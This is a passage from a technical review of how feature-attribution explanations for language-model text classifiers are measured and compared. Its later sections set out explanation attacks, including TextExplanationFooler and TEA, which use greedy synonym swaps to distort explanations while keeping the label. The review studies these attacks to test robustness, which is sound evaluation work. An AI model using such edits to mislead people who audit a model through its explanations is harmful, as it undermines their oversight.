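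| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Gradient norms overlapped by 68 per cent between the two trained models, but they overlapped just as much with a model that had never learned the task. Most of that agreement must therefore come from something other than training on the task, such as the text or the pretrained encoder. Comparing the 68 per cent only with the overlap expected by chance, about 14 per cent for two random sets of this size, would not have revealed this. Kernel SHAP distinguishes the two cases well on average, though for RoBERTa on film reviews it overlapped by 85 per cent with the untrained model and by only 50 per cent with the other trained one.

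Two models can predict the same labels for nearly all the test texts and still rely on different words, especially when several words in a review indicate the same label. Their explanations should then differ. Zafar and colleagues are therefore too strict when they regard the two trained models as almost functionally equivalent and expect their attributions to match. Retraining variation shows how much an explanation depends on the particular training run, and it can't be read as an error rate for the explanation method.

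*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) similarly found, on French press articles, that models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy but variable explanations. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, examined when this happens. They fine-tuned 200 models per dataset and explained the predictions with LRP, which involves no sampling, so all the variation came from training. For each text, they correlated every model's explanation with the mean explanation of the other models and averaged the correlations.

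When models had to tell ten-word sentences containing "John" from those containing "James", the correlations were close to 1. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but the correlation fell to around 0.7 for the sentences without "John", which had no word marking their class. Random explanations would give about 0, so 0.7 is far above chance but clearly below what the same models achieve on sentences with "John". Stability also differed between two real tasks, sorting scientific abstracts and sorting press articles, so a baseline from one task may not suit another.

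Their 0.7 is also a correlation with the mean explanation, not between two typical explanations. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual explanations, so each one correlates better with the mean than with another single explanation. If all pairs of models agree equally well, a correlation of 0.7 with the mean of 99 others corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two models.

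### Cut-offs in published attacks

Studies that attack explanations usually count an attack as successful once the similarity falls below a fixed threshold. Atmakuri and colleagues call this threshold "application specific" and use both 0.6 and 0.5 for the cosine. After misspellings, 770 of their 872 texts (88 per cent) fell below 0.6. They also report that 705 texts (81 per cent) fell below 0.5 while the sentence stayed similar in meaning. Because the second count adds a condition on meaning, comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. Their search also stops as soon as a text crosses the threshold, when continuing might have lowered the similarity further. An evaluator therefore can't apply a stricter threshold to the results afterwards.

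In their 2025 study, Burger and colleagues avoided this problem by running a fresh attack on LIME for each cut-off and each similarity measure, in batches of 50 examples. These are the success rates on tweets:

| Similarity measure | Below 30% | Below 40% | Below 50% | Below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 2% | 24% | 88% | 100% |
| Spearman's footrule | 14% | 38% | 83% | 100% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 12% | 26% | 40% | 40% |
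| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 28% |
| Kendall distance | 95% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The Jaccard index is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. Spearman's footrule adds up how far each word moves between the two rankings. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list, and a higher p spreads the weight further down. The Kendall distance, as defined in this study, counts the positions where the two lists have different words.

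With the Jaccard index, moving the cut-off from 40 to 50 per cent raises the attack success rate from 24 to 88 per cent. With 50 texts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 24 per cent rate is roughly 14 to 37 per cent, so the small sample can't explain the jump. With the Kendall distance, nearly every attack counts as a success, which Burger and colleagues attribute to LIME's instability. The Kendall cut-offs lie within the range that LIME produces without any attack.

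A baseline gives a less arbitrary cut-off. The evaluator can rerun the explainer on unchanged texts and find the similarity that only 5 per cent of the reruns fall below. An attack then has to push the similarity below this cut-off on clearly more than 5 per cent of the texts to show more than the explainer's normal variation. If the attack tries many edits per text, a fair comparison needs as many reruns of each unchanged text. Reruns of a deterministic method are identical, so the evaluator can instead use small edits that were not chosen to lower the similarity.

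Researchers can also do without a cut-off. In their work on transformers, Ivankay and colleagues report a robustness constant that relates the change in the attributions to the change in the text, with higher values meaning lower robustness. Plotting the full distribution of similarities is simpler and lets readers apply their own cut-off, provided that the search didn't stop when it reached a preset one.

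### Different texts with the same label

Sakib and colleagues' Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is the average cosine similarity between texts with the same label. They interpret a value close to 1 as consistent reasoning.

It is doubtful that such texts should have similar explanations. "Warm film" and "funny film" are both positive in the bag-of-words model, but for different reasons, so their explanations should differ. A high score might even indicate a flawed classifier. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" to recognise atheism would tend to have similar explanations across that class because it repeatedly used the same irrelevant word.

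The chance calculation also shows that, when entries are matched by position, two texts with no consistently treated words can have a positive expected cosine if their scores have a positive mean. If the scores' standard deviation is about twice their mean, the expected cosine would be 0.2, close to the highest ESS in the study. Before interpreting an ESS, one should therefore compute the same average after shuffling the scores within each text, and also for pairs of texts with different labels.

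Sakib and colleagues also replaced words with synonyms and found that BERT's ESS on test sentences fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945, with a p-value of 0.021. However, each ESS averages comparisons between texts within one version of the dataset, original or paraphrased, and never compares a text with its own paraphrase. Every explanation could change while the ESS stayed the same, so comparing each text with its paraphrase would be a better test of stability.

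### Comparing distributions of scores

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, test whether a feature ranking is clear enough to hold despite the explainer's own noise. They run the explainer 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores. The distance between two features is 1 minus the ratio of the area their distributions share to the total area they cover. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if every pair of its top k features is separated by at least a chosen distance.

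If the scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the distance is

d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / (2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. Suppose that the scores in A are averages over many runs, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. "Warm" and "funny" differ by 0.5, so d is 0.81. "Funny" and "moving" differ by 1.0, which gives 0.98, and "moving" and "film" have a distance of 0.81 again. With a threshold of 0.8, the whole ranking is stable. With a threshold of 0.9, it is stable only for the first word, so the choice of cut-off matters here as well.

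Unlike the ESS, this approach compares words within one text and doesn't require different texts to have the same explanation. Conti and colleagues also include an explainer that returns random scores, so readers can see the k-stability of scores that carry no information. Their experiments use tabular data. On text, 50 runs of Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples would take about 28 minutes for one Yelp review at the speed Yang and colleagues measured.

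Looking at each word's distribution separately can understate the stability of a ranking. If the scores for "warm" and "funny" rise and fall together across runs, their distributions may overlap heavily even though "warm" ranks first every time. Counting the runs in which "warm" scores higher than "funny" would show that the order is stable. A deterministic explainer passes either test because it produces the same ranking in every run, even if that ranking is bad.

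### Averages, worst cases and confidence intervals

If nine edits to a text leave the cosine similarity at 0.95 and a tenth lowers it to 0.10, the average is 0.865 and the minimum is 0.10. If the edits resemble ordinary typos, the average describes what users can expect from such typos. The minimum matters if someone might search for a damaging edit. Trying more edits can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so readers can't interpret it without knowing how many edits were tried. Its baseline should be the minimum from an equal number of harmless reruns.

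Confidence intervals need care because cosines from the same text resemble one another. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 edits to each of 50 texts, which gives 1,000 cosines. The average cosine varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the edits to any one text vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.10. Treating all 1,000 values as independent gives a standard error of 0.006. The correct value is

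√(0.15²/50 + 0.10²/1,000) = 0.021

which is almost four times as large. Doubling the number of edits per text hardly changes it, while doubling the number of texts reduces it to 0.015.

The evaluator should therefore average the cosines for each text first and calculate the interval from the 50 averages. To compare two explanation methods, it is best to apply both to the same texts and analyse the 50 differences. Similarly, five repeated runs on one input form ten pairs, but Hwang and colleagues point out that these pairs share runs and are not independent observations.

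## When the measures rank the same explanations differently

Descriptive accuracy, cosine similarity and Lp distances can disagree about which explanation is best, even for a model whose exact attribution vector is known. For the four-word sentiment model and "warm funny moving film", that vector is A = (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0). Three other explanations each depart from it in one way:

- B = (4.0, 3.0, 1.0, 0.0) doubles every score.
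- C = (1.5, 2.0, 0.5, 0.0) swaps the scores of "warm" and "funny".
- D = (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 1.8) gives "film" a high score, although the word has no effect on the model.

The table compares them, with the best result among B, C and D in bold. The last two rows show −A, which is A with every sign reversed.

| Explanation | Cosine with A | L2 from A | L∞ from A | DA₁ | DA₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | **1.000** | 2.550 | 2.0 | **0.731** | **0.378** |
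| C | 0.962 | **0.707** | **0.5** | 0.818 | **0.378** |
| D | 0.817 | 1.800 | 1.8 | **0.731** | 0.731 |
| −A, ranked by absolute score | −1.000 | 5.099 | 4.0 | 0.731 | 0.378 |
| −A, ranked by signed score | −1.000 | 5.099 | 4.0 | 0.953 | 0.924 |

Cosine similarity ranks B first because it ignores scale. L2 distance ranks B last, behind even D, because the doubling changes three scores by a large amount. It favors C, where only two scores are off, by 0.5 each. But that small change puts "funny" ahead of "warm", so the deletion test removes the less important word first and C gets the worst DA₁.

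DA₁ is the same for B and D, since both rank "warm" first and DA₁ depends only on the top word. D's mistake appears at k = 2, when the test removes "film" instead of "funny" and the probability stays at 0.731. DA₂ is the same for B and C, because removing "warm" and "funny" in either order leaves the same text. The area under the whole DA curve differs for all three, at 0.497 for B, 0.519 for C and 0.613 for D.

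Cosine similarity ranks the explanations in the same order as that area, but only because the reference here is the exact vector. In practice the reference is usually another explanation of unknown quality. If D were the reference, a doubled copy of D would have a cosine of 1 and the exact vector A would have 0.817.

When words are ranked by absolute score, A and −A have the same DA, even though −A wrongly scores "warm" and "funny" as evidence against the positive class. Ranking by signed score reveals the error, because "film" and "moving" are then removed first and the probability hardly falls.

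### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Researchers often use a third kind of measure, which compares the order of the words or the set of words at the top. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each word. For n words without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of words instead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

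Both run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Top-k overlap ignores the order within the top k words. If two explanations share m of those words, then

top-k overlap = m / k

Jaccard index = m / (2k − m)

| Compared with A | Spearman | Kendall | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.5 |
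| −A, by absolute score | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1 | 1 |
| −A, by signed score | −1.0 | −1.000 | 0 | 0 |

These measures ignore how far apart the scores are. If "warm" and "funny" scored 2.00 and 1.99, swapping them would lower Spearman's correlation by the same 0.2, although the swap would hardly matter.

Rank correlation over a whole text also gives a lot of weight to unimportant words. Suppose two explanations of a twenty-word text agree exactly on the top three words and order the other seventeen at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, 136 involve only the seventeen, so the expected Kendall correlation is 54/190, or about 0.28, even though the top-3 overlap is 1.

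Two LIME explanations in a 2025 study by Burger and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. One is for a text describing heartburn and stomach pain, and the other is for the same text with "lot" changed to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" ranks first in both explanations, but several lower-ranked words change position. The similarity is 0.90 by a weighted Jaccard index, 0.72 by the ordinary Jaccard index, 0.50 by Spearman's footrule and only 0.10 by the study's Kendall measure, which counts only words that keep exactly the same rank.

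### Which question each measure answers

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the prediction depend on the highest-ranked words? | Descriptive accuracy |
| Do two explanations divide the weight among the words in the same proportions? | Cosine similarity |
| How much did the scores change in total? | L1 or L2 distance |
| How large was the biggest change in any one score? | L∞ distance |
| Do two explanations put the words in the same order? | Rank correlation |
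| Would someone who reads only the top k words see the same ones? | Top-k overlap |

Data scientists seem to care most about the last two questions. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-one said that two explanations disagree if their top features differ, and 18 said they disagree if the order of those features differs. Nineteen mentioned differences in the sign of a contribution, which top-k overlap and a ranking by absolute score both miss. Twenty-four said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. If they are right, an Lp distance between raw LIME and SHAP vectors means little. The objection doesn't apply to comparing one method's scores before and after an edit.

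Krishna and colleagues therefore defined four kinds of agreement between two explanations' top k features, ranked by absolute score. Feature agreement is the fraction of these features that the explanations share. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those with both. For A and −A at k = 3, feature and rank agreement are 1, while sign and signed rank agreement are 0.

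### A cosine of 0.997 with a different top five

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) applies several similarity measures to the same explanations. Its classifiers use 39 tabular features of network traffic to separate attacks from normal activity. Tolay changed some of the features slightly, kept only the changes that left the predicted class the same and the confidence within 0.05, and compared the SHAP explanations before and after. For an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, the median cosine similarity was 0.997 and the median L1 change, after normalisation, was 0.109. The median Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.667, so typically one of the five was replaced.

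These results are compatible because a few large scores can determine the cosine almost completely. Swapping the last two scores in (10, 5, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.4) leaves the cosine between the original and changed scores above 0.999, but changes which feature ranks fifth. An analyst who reads a list of the top five features would see a different feature there, though it may have hardly affected the prediction.

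The choice of measure also reversed a comparison between classes. For the XGBoost model, explanations of attacks had a higher mean Spearman correlation than explanations of normal traffic (0.968 against 0.953) but a lower mean cosine (0.928 against 0.982). The 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. Tolay ranked features by absolute score for the Spearman correlation but kept the signs for the cosine, so changes of sign may explain part of the reversal.

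### Deletion scores and similarity on the same texts

Tolay did not run a deletion test in this comparison. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, measured both comprehensiveness and stability for explanations of text classifiers. For stability, they searched for the synonym substitutions that changed the ranking of the words most, while limiting the change in the model's score, and then took Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. These are some of their results for BERT, from 200 texts per dataset:

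| Method | SST-2, comprehensiveness | SST-2, stability | AG News, comprehensiveness | AG News, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.850 | 0.251 | 0.843 |
| Gradient × input | 0.257 | 0.336 | 0.081 | 0.390 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.604 | 0.233 | 0.609 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | −0.343 | 0.039 | −0.392 |

Occlusion works like leave-one-out, but replaces each token with a reference value instead of deleting it. It scores better than the gradient norm on comprehensiveness but worse on stability, both on the film-review sentences of SST-2 and on Yelp reviews. On the news articles of AG News, the gradient norm scores better on both measures. Yin and colleagues describe the correlation between their criteria as relatively low in some cases, and advise choosing a method by the kind of faithfulness one needs.

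Occlusion's lead in comprehensiveness and the gradient norm's lead in stability may partly reflect how the methods work. Occlusion resembles the deletion test, which helps its comprehensiveness. The gradient norm may owe some of its stability to things other than the trained classifier, since Zafar and colleagues found that its top words overlapped just as much with those of an untrained model. Gradient × input on SST-2 is a clearer case of the two properties differing, because its comprehensiveness is close to that of random scores while its rankings are much more stable than random ones.

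*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) also evaluates the same text explanations for faithfulness, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and for robustness, using the average Jaccard index. Because both studies compare rankings or sets of words, neither shows how deletion scores relate to cosine similarity or Lp distances on text. An evaluator could test this by computing a deletion score and a cosine similarity or Lp distance for each text, then correlating them across texts of similar length. There is no reason to expect one fixed correlation, because a stable explainer may be accurate or inaccurate.

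Stability and faithfulness sometimes conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order). Suppose two equally accurate sentiment classifiers differ only in that one relies on "superb" and the other on "masterpiece", words that usually occur together in their training data. A faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so it isn't stable. Averaging attributions over many such models gives a stable result, but it leaves the two words tied and no longer describes any single model.

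Shanklin and colleagues proved that deletion-based criteria can also reverse one another's rankings, and in *DocXEval* two faithfulness metrics correlated with none of the others. The meaning of a single score is also unclear. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) conclude in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that sufficiency gives only relative information.

A comparison of two explanations can include the classifier. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for dependent features, compares full and lightweight versions of its explanations by rank correlation, the Jaccard index of the top features and the largest vertical gap between their deletion or insertion curves. (An insertion curve adds features back in order of attribution.) For the deletion curves in the four-word example, the largest gap from A is 0 for B, 0.087 for C and 0.354 for D. Two rankings with a small gap have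 nearly the same effect on the prediction, but they may still put different words first when several words carry the same evidence.

### How much attribution methods disagree

Before testing descriptive accuracy, Warnecke and colleagues compared the ten highest-scored features from each of their six methods (the top 50 for DAMD, whose inputs are very long). These features differed considerably between methods. On VulDeePecker, where the features are code tokens, every method chose a different top ten, yet LIME and Integrated Gradients almost tied on the area under the DA curve. This may be because different tokens carry the same evidence, or because each method does better on different snippets and the averages happen to match.

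Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on a recurrent network that classified AG News texts by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text length. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. Feature agreement was higher, reaching 0.61 between the gradient method and gradient × input. Part of the difference arises because rank agreement counts a word only if it has the same position in both explanations. If one explanation puts an extra word at the top, every other word moves down a place, so rank agreement falls to zero even though ten of the eleven words are the same.

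They also found more disagreement on text than on tabular data, and suggested that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Some of that difference could be due to chance, because two random explanations of n features share k/n of their top k on average. This is 0.25 for the top 11 of about 44 words, and 0.71 for the criminal-justice dataset COMPAS, where they used the top 5 of 7 features.

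Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, extended a workshop paper of 2021 and measured Kendall's correlation over all the tokens of each text. They explained predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and of a bidirectional recurrent network (BiLSTM) on five datasets. Two of the methods, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, approximate SHAP values, the first by building on Integrated Gradients and the second by building on DeepLIFT. These are the average correlations on SST-2:

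| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Agreement was lower for the transformer on every pair in the table. The correlation fell by about half for the pairs that share an implementation, and it fell nearly to zero for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Some of the low values may exaggerate the practical differences. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", the average correlation is 0.01 even though the heatmaps highlight roughly the same words.

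### Why agreement between two methods is weak evidence

Researchers had used such correlations to judge whether attention weights explain a prediction, assuming that a good explanation should agree with established methods. Neely and colleagues argue against this practice, partly because the established methods don't agree with one another. A further reason, from their table, is that agreement seems to depend more on how the methods calculate their scores than on what they are meant to estimate. On DistilBERT, the correlation is 0.04 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are meant to estimate the same quantity, and 0.50 between Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which share much of their calculation.

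Agreement between methods would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Suppose each of two methods finds the most important word of a twenty-word text half the time, and otherwise picks one of the other words at random. They pick the same word in about 26 per cent of texts, and when they do, they are right 95 per cent of the time. Now suppose that both methods pick the first word whenever they are wrong, and that the first word is never the right answer. They then agree on half the texts, but when they agree they are right only 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than either method alone.

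Such shared preferences are a realistic concern. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attribution methods have lexical and position preferences. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) found that explainers sometimes favour stopwords, such as "the" and "of", which can inflate the overlap between explanations of similar texts. The study therefore excluded stopwords when comparing the top ten words.

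Similarity between explanations can even be a sign of failure. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares explanations of the same text for different classes. A method that responds to the prediction should rank the words differently for each class. Raw attention weights, attention rollout (which combines the weights across layers) and a partial form of LRP had Kendall correlations near 1, meaning they highlighted almost the same words for every class.

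Developers can also train a model so that its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much the explanations disagree. Higher agreement might mean that the model has become simpler and easier to explain, since the common methods agree on the logit of a purely additive model. But agreement alone doesn't show that the explanations have become more faithful.

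Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, the same path from the baseline to the text, the same distribution of altered texts and the same rule for the model's output when words are missing. Otherwise the methods compute different quantities, and both results can be correct. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or tokens. Many practitioners have no such procedure. In 86 per cent of responses to a user study by Krishna and colleagues, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

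Testing each method against the model is more useful than Neely and colleagues' suggestion of asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, which would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for features inside a language model, not for words, with the measured effects of changing those features. Most of the associations between scores and effects were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Scores computed separately for each input predicted the direction of an effect better than global scores did, but they were not reliably better at identifying which features mattered.

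## Testing explanations on deliberately altered texts

To measure robustness, an evaluator searches for a small change to a text that keeps the predicted label but changes the attribution vector as much as possible. Researchers call this an explanation attack, even when a developer runs it as a test. The result is usually a similarity score or the percentage of texts on which the attack succeeded. Both depend heavily on which edits the search allows and how it measures similarity.

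### How the search works

The published attacks on text classifiers differ in detail but follow much the same steps:

1. Explain the original text and store the attribution vector.
2. Decide which words to edit first, for example by masking each word and seeing how much the explanation changes.
3. Generate candidate edits for the first word, such as synonyms.
4. Discard any candidate that changes the predicted label or breaks a rule about grammar or meaning.
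5. Explain each remaining version of the text and keep the one whose explanation is least similar to the original, provided it is less similar than the best version so far.
6. Go on to the next word, and stop when the similarity falls below a preset threshold or the search reaches its limit on edited words.

This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best edit available at each step and never goes back to try another combination.

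The four-word sentiment model shows how the rules affect the outcome. The exact vector for "warm funny moving film" is A = (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0). Suppose the search can choose from five replacements, and each new word takes over the entry of the old one:

| Replacement | New attribution vector | Logit | Cosine with A | L2 from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film → movie | (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) | 3.0 | 1 | 0 |
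| warm → heartwarming | (4.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) | 5.0 | 0.958 | 2.0 |
| funny → hilarious | (2.0, 3.0, 0.5, 0.0) | 4.5 | 0.943 | 1.5 |
| warm → mild | (0.3, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) | 1.3 | 0.756 | 1.7 |
| warm → tepid | (−1.8, 1.5, 0.5, 0.0) | −0.8 | −0.180 | 3.8 |

"Tepid" changes the explanation most, but it makes the prediction negative, so the search discards it. Minimising the cosine similarity then selects "mild", while maximising the L2 distance selects "heartwarming", which leaves the order of the words unchanged.

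If the cosine search then replaces "funny" with "hilarious", the similarity drops to 0.687. With a threshold of 0.7, the attack succeeds, but it has changed two of the four words. If edits were limited to 30 per cent of the words, only one change would be allowed and the attack would fail. A stricter check on meaning might also have ruled out "mild", since a mild film is not the same as a warm one.

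The search takes a lot of computation because every candidate needs a new explanation. For a 45-word news item, masking each word in turn takes 45 explanations. Testing 15 candidate replacements for each of 18 words takes another 270. With LIME at 5,000 samples per explanation, these 315 explanations would require about 1.6 million queries to the classifier for one text.

### Misspellings, synonyms, inflections and deletions

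Atmakuri and colleagues attacked Integrated Gradients explanations of a RoBERTa model that classified film-review sentences with 94 per cent accuracy. They used the 872 validation sentences of SST-2 and generally allowed the search to change up to 30 per cent of the words. To check meaning, they used a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. These are their results:

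| Edit | Successful attacks | Label changed | Meaning changed | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 86.0% | 4.3% | 8.5% | 1.8 |
| Synonym | 67.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% | 1.6 |
| Inflection (such as a change of tense) | 39.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0 |
| Deletion | 32.1% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 3.0 |

An attack succeeded if it left the label unchanged and lowered the cosine similarity enough. For most of the misspelled sentences, the similarity was around 0.4. Atmakuri and colleagues also recorded the L∞ distance for each sentence but did not use it to decide whether an attack succeeded.

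They conclude that Integrated Gradients is not robust to misspellings and synonyms but largely robust to deletion. But comparing misspelling with deletion is unfair because the misspellings altered the highest-scored word (such as "astounding" to "astoumding"), while the deletions removed the lowest-scored ones. Removing one low-scored word succeeded on only 7 per cent of the sentences. Much of the gap between 86.0 and 32.1 per cent may come from the importance of the edited words. Misspelling and deleting the same words would separate the effect of word importance from that of the type of edit.

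Both edits can also disturb the alignment of the vectors, and the two attacks may have used different thresholds, 0.5 for the deletion search and 0.6 for misspellings. The synonym result is easier to interpret because it is less affected by alignment errors, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the search, since there is no comparison with randomly chosen synonyms.

Finding good synonyms was difficult. The dictionary WordNet does not distinguish between the senses of a word, so replacing "last" with a synonym turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes". BERT's predictions for a masked word fitted the sentence but were often unrelated to the original word. Atmakuri and colleagues chose counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted so that antonyms are not close together.

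### TextExplanationFooler

TextExplanationFooler (TEF), which Ivankay and colleagues published in 2022, also takes its synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings. It considers up to 15 candidates for each word, skips stopwords and allows only replacements with the same part of speech. Its search maximises the Pearson distance between the explanations. It needs only the classifier's outputs and explanations, although the explanation method may use gradients.

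Ivankay and colleagues tested TEF on five datasets and six types of classifier, from a convolutional network to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The explanations came from gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention weights. For comparison, they ran an attack under the same rules that chose both the order of word edits and the synonyms at random. TEF reduced similarity more than the random attack for every dataset, classifier and explanation method. Gradients and Integrated Gradients were not clearly more robust in any one type of classifier, but attention weights were more robust in the transformers than in the other classifiers.

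They also randomised one part of the attack at a time. Choosing the synonyms at random weakened the attack more than choosing the words at random, so the choice of synonym matters more than which word the search edits first.

An attacker can disturb a classifier's explanations without access to the classifier. Edits found with one model and explanation method also disturbed the explanations from other models and methods, though less than a direct attack did. With about 10 per cent of the words changed, some transferred edits lowered the average correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random edits. Ivankay and colleagues also compiled lists of the most frequent replacements and applied them to new texts without querying any model, which lowered the correlations too.

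Some of the listed synonyms are also poor, such as "cinematographic" for "film", "tar" for "oil" and "Goldman" for "Reuters". In one news item, the attack replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", and the correlation between the explanations fell to −0.07 while the classifier remained 97 per cent confident in the label "World". The topic is still world news, but the article is now about a different politician, so this example is weak evidence that the explanation changed without good reason. Similarity scores from a sentence encoder stayed above 0.7 in most cases, which evidently doesn't rule out such changes.

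### Dividing the change in explanation by the change in text

TEF limits how many words the search can edit but treats a barely noticeable edit like a clumsy one. In their later work on transformers, Ivankay and colleagues therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in the text:

k(s) = max d(A(s′), A(s)) / dₛ(s′, s)

Here s is the original text, s′ is an altered text close to s with the same predicted label, d is the Pearson distance between their attribution vectors, and dₛ is the distance between the texts. The robustness constant is the average of k(s) over a dataset. The distance between texts is measured both with sentence encoders and by the relative increase in perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text.

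One of their examples is the sentence "press the delete key". TEF replaced "press" with "newspaper", which gave a correlation of 0.6 between the explanations and a similarity of 0.8 between the sentences. Replacing it with "hit" gave a correlation of −0.05 and a sentence similarity of 0.98. The distances between the explanations are 0.2 and 0.525, so

"newspaper": 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.0

"hit": 0.525 / (1 − 0.98) = 26

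Ivankay and colleagues report 1.1 and 30, and rounding accounts for the differences. The second edit is much stronger evidence of fragility, and the ratio correctly reflects this. But when the texts are nearly identical, a small change in the similarity score can change the ratio greatly. If the encoder had given "hit" a similarity of 0.99, k would have doubled to about 53 with no change in the explanation. A few texts like this can dominate an average, so the median is worth reporting as well.

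The word "hit" came from TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA), their successor to TEF. It masks words and takes replacements from DistilBERT, a small language model that uses the surrounding sentence as context. Masking several words at once keeps its running time close to TEF's. For most classifiers and explanation methods, k, averaged over different limits on the number of edits, was 30 to 50 per cent higher with TEA than with TEF when they measured text distance with sentence encoders. It was 50 to 150 per cent higher when they used perplexity. Some of the perplexity gain is expected, because words suggested by one language model are likely to have low perplexity under another.

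A replacement word can sound natural and still change the meaning, which is why Atmakuri and colleagues had rejected BERT's suggestions. In a sports report about the Pittsburgh quarterback Ben Roethlisberger, TEA changed "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which sets him against his own team. The encoder still gave the altered report a semantic similarity of 0.97 with the original, so the report's high k of 14.9 depends on a similarity score that didn't reflect the error.

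The search may also miss the highest value of k. The formula requires the edit with the largest ratio, but the published algorithm compares candidates only by how much they change the explanation. It can therefore miss a subtler edit that changes the explanation slightly less but has a higher ratio.

### Comparing explanation methods under attack

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, used an attack to compare five explanation methods. They took 500 correctly classified texts from each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, and replaced one, two or three words in each. Their replacements shared the original word's sememes, which are basic units of meaning, so "author" could replace "writer" because both involve a human, literature and compiling. For BERT on SST-2, replacing one word gave these results:

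| Method | Words with a changed rank | Spearman correlation | Words shared in the top five | Spearman, random word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79.9% | 0.80 | 3.87 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 86.8% | 0.71 | 3.45 | 0.80 |
| Leave-one-out | 89.1% | 0.64 | 3.14 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 92.9% | 0.55 | 2.92 | 0.65 |
| Gradient × input | 93.0% | 0.48 | 2.83 | 0.62 |

The last column comes from a weaker attack that edited words in random order but still looked for the most damaging replacement. The ranking of the methods is the same under this attack, and it also held on IMDB and with a recurrent network. Because it is consistent across these tests, the ranking is more credible than any single score.

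Yang and colleagues conclude that methods that alter the input, such as LIME and leave-one-out, are more stable than gradient-based ones. Their table doesn't support this generalization, because Integrated Gradients is gradient-based and ranks above leave-one-out. They call the least stable method "Vanilla Gradient", which is misleading because their formula multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, making it gradient × input. Yin and colleagues had also found gradient × input much less stable than the gradient norm.

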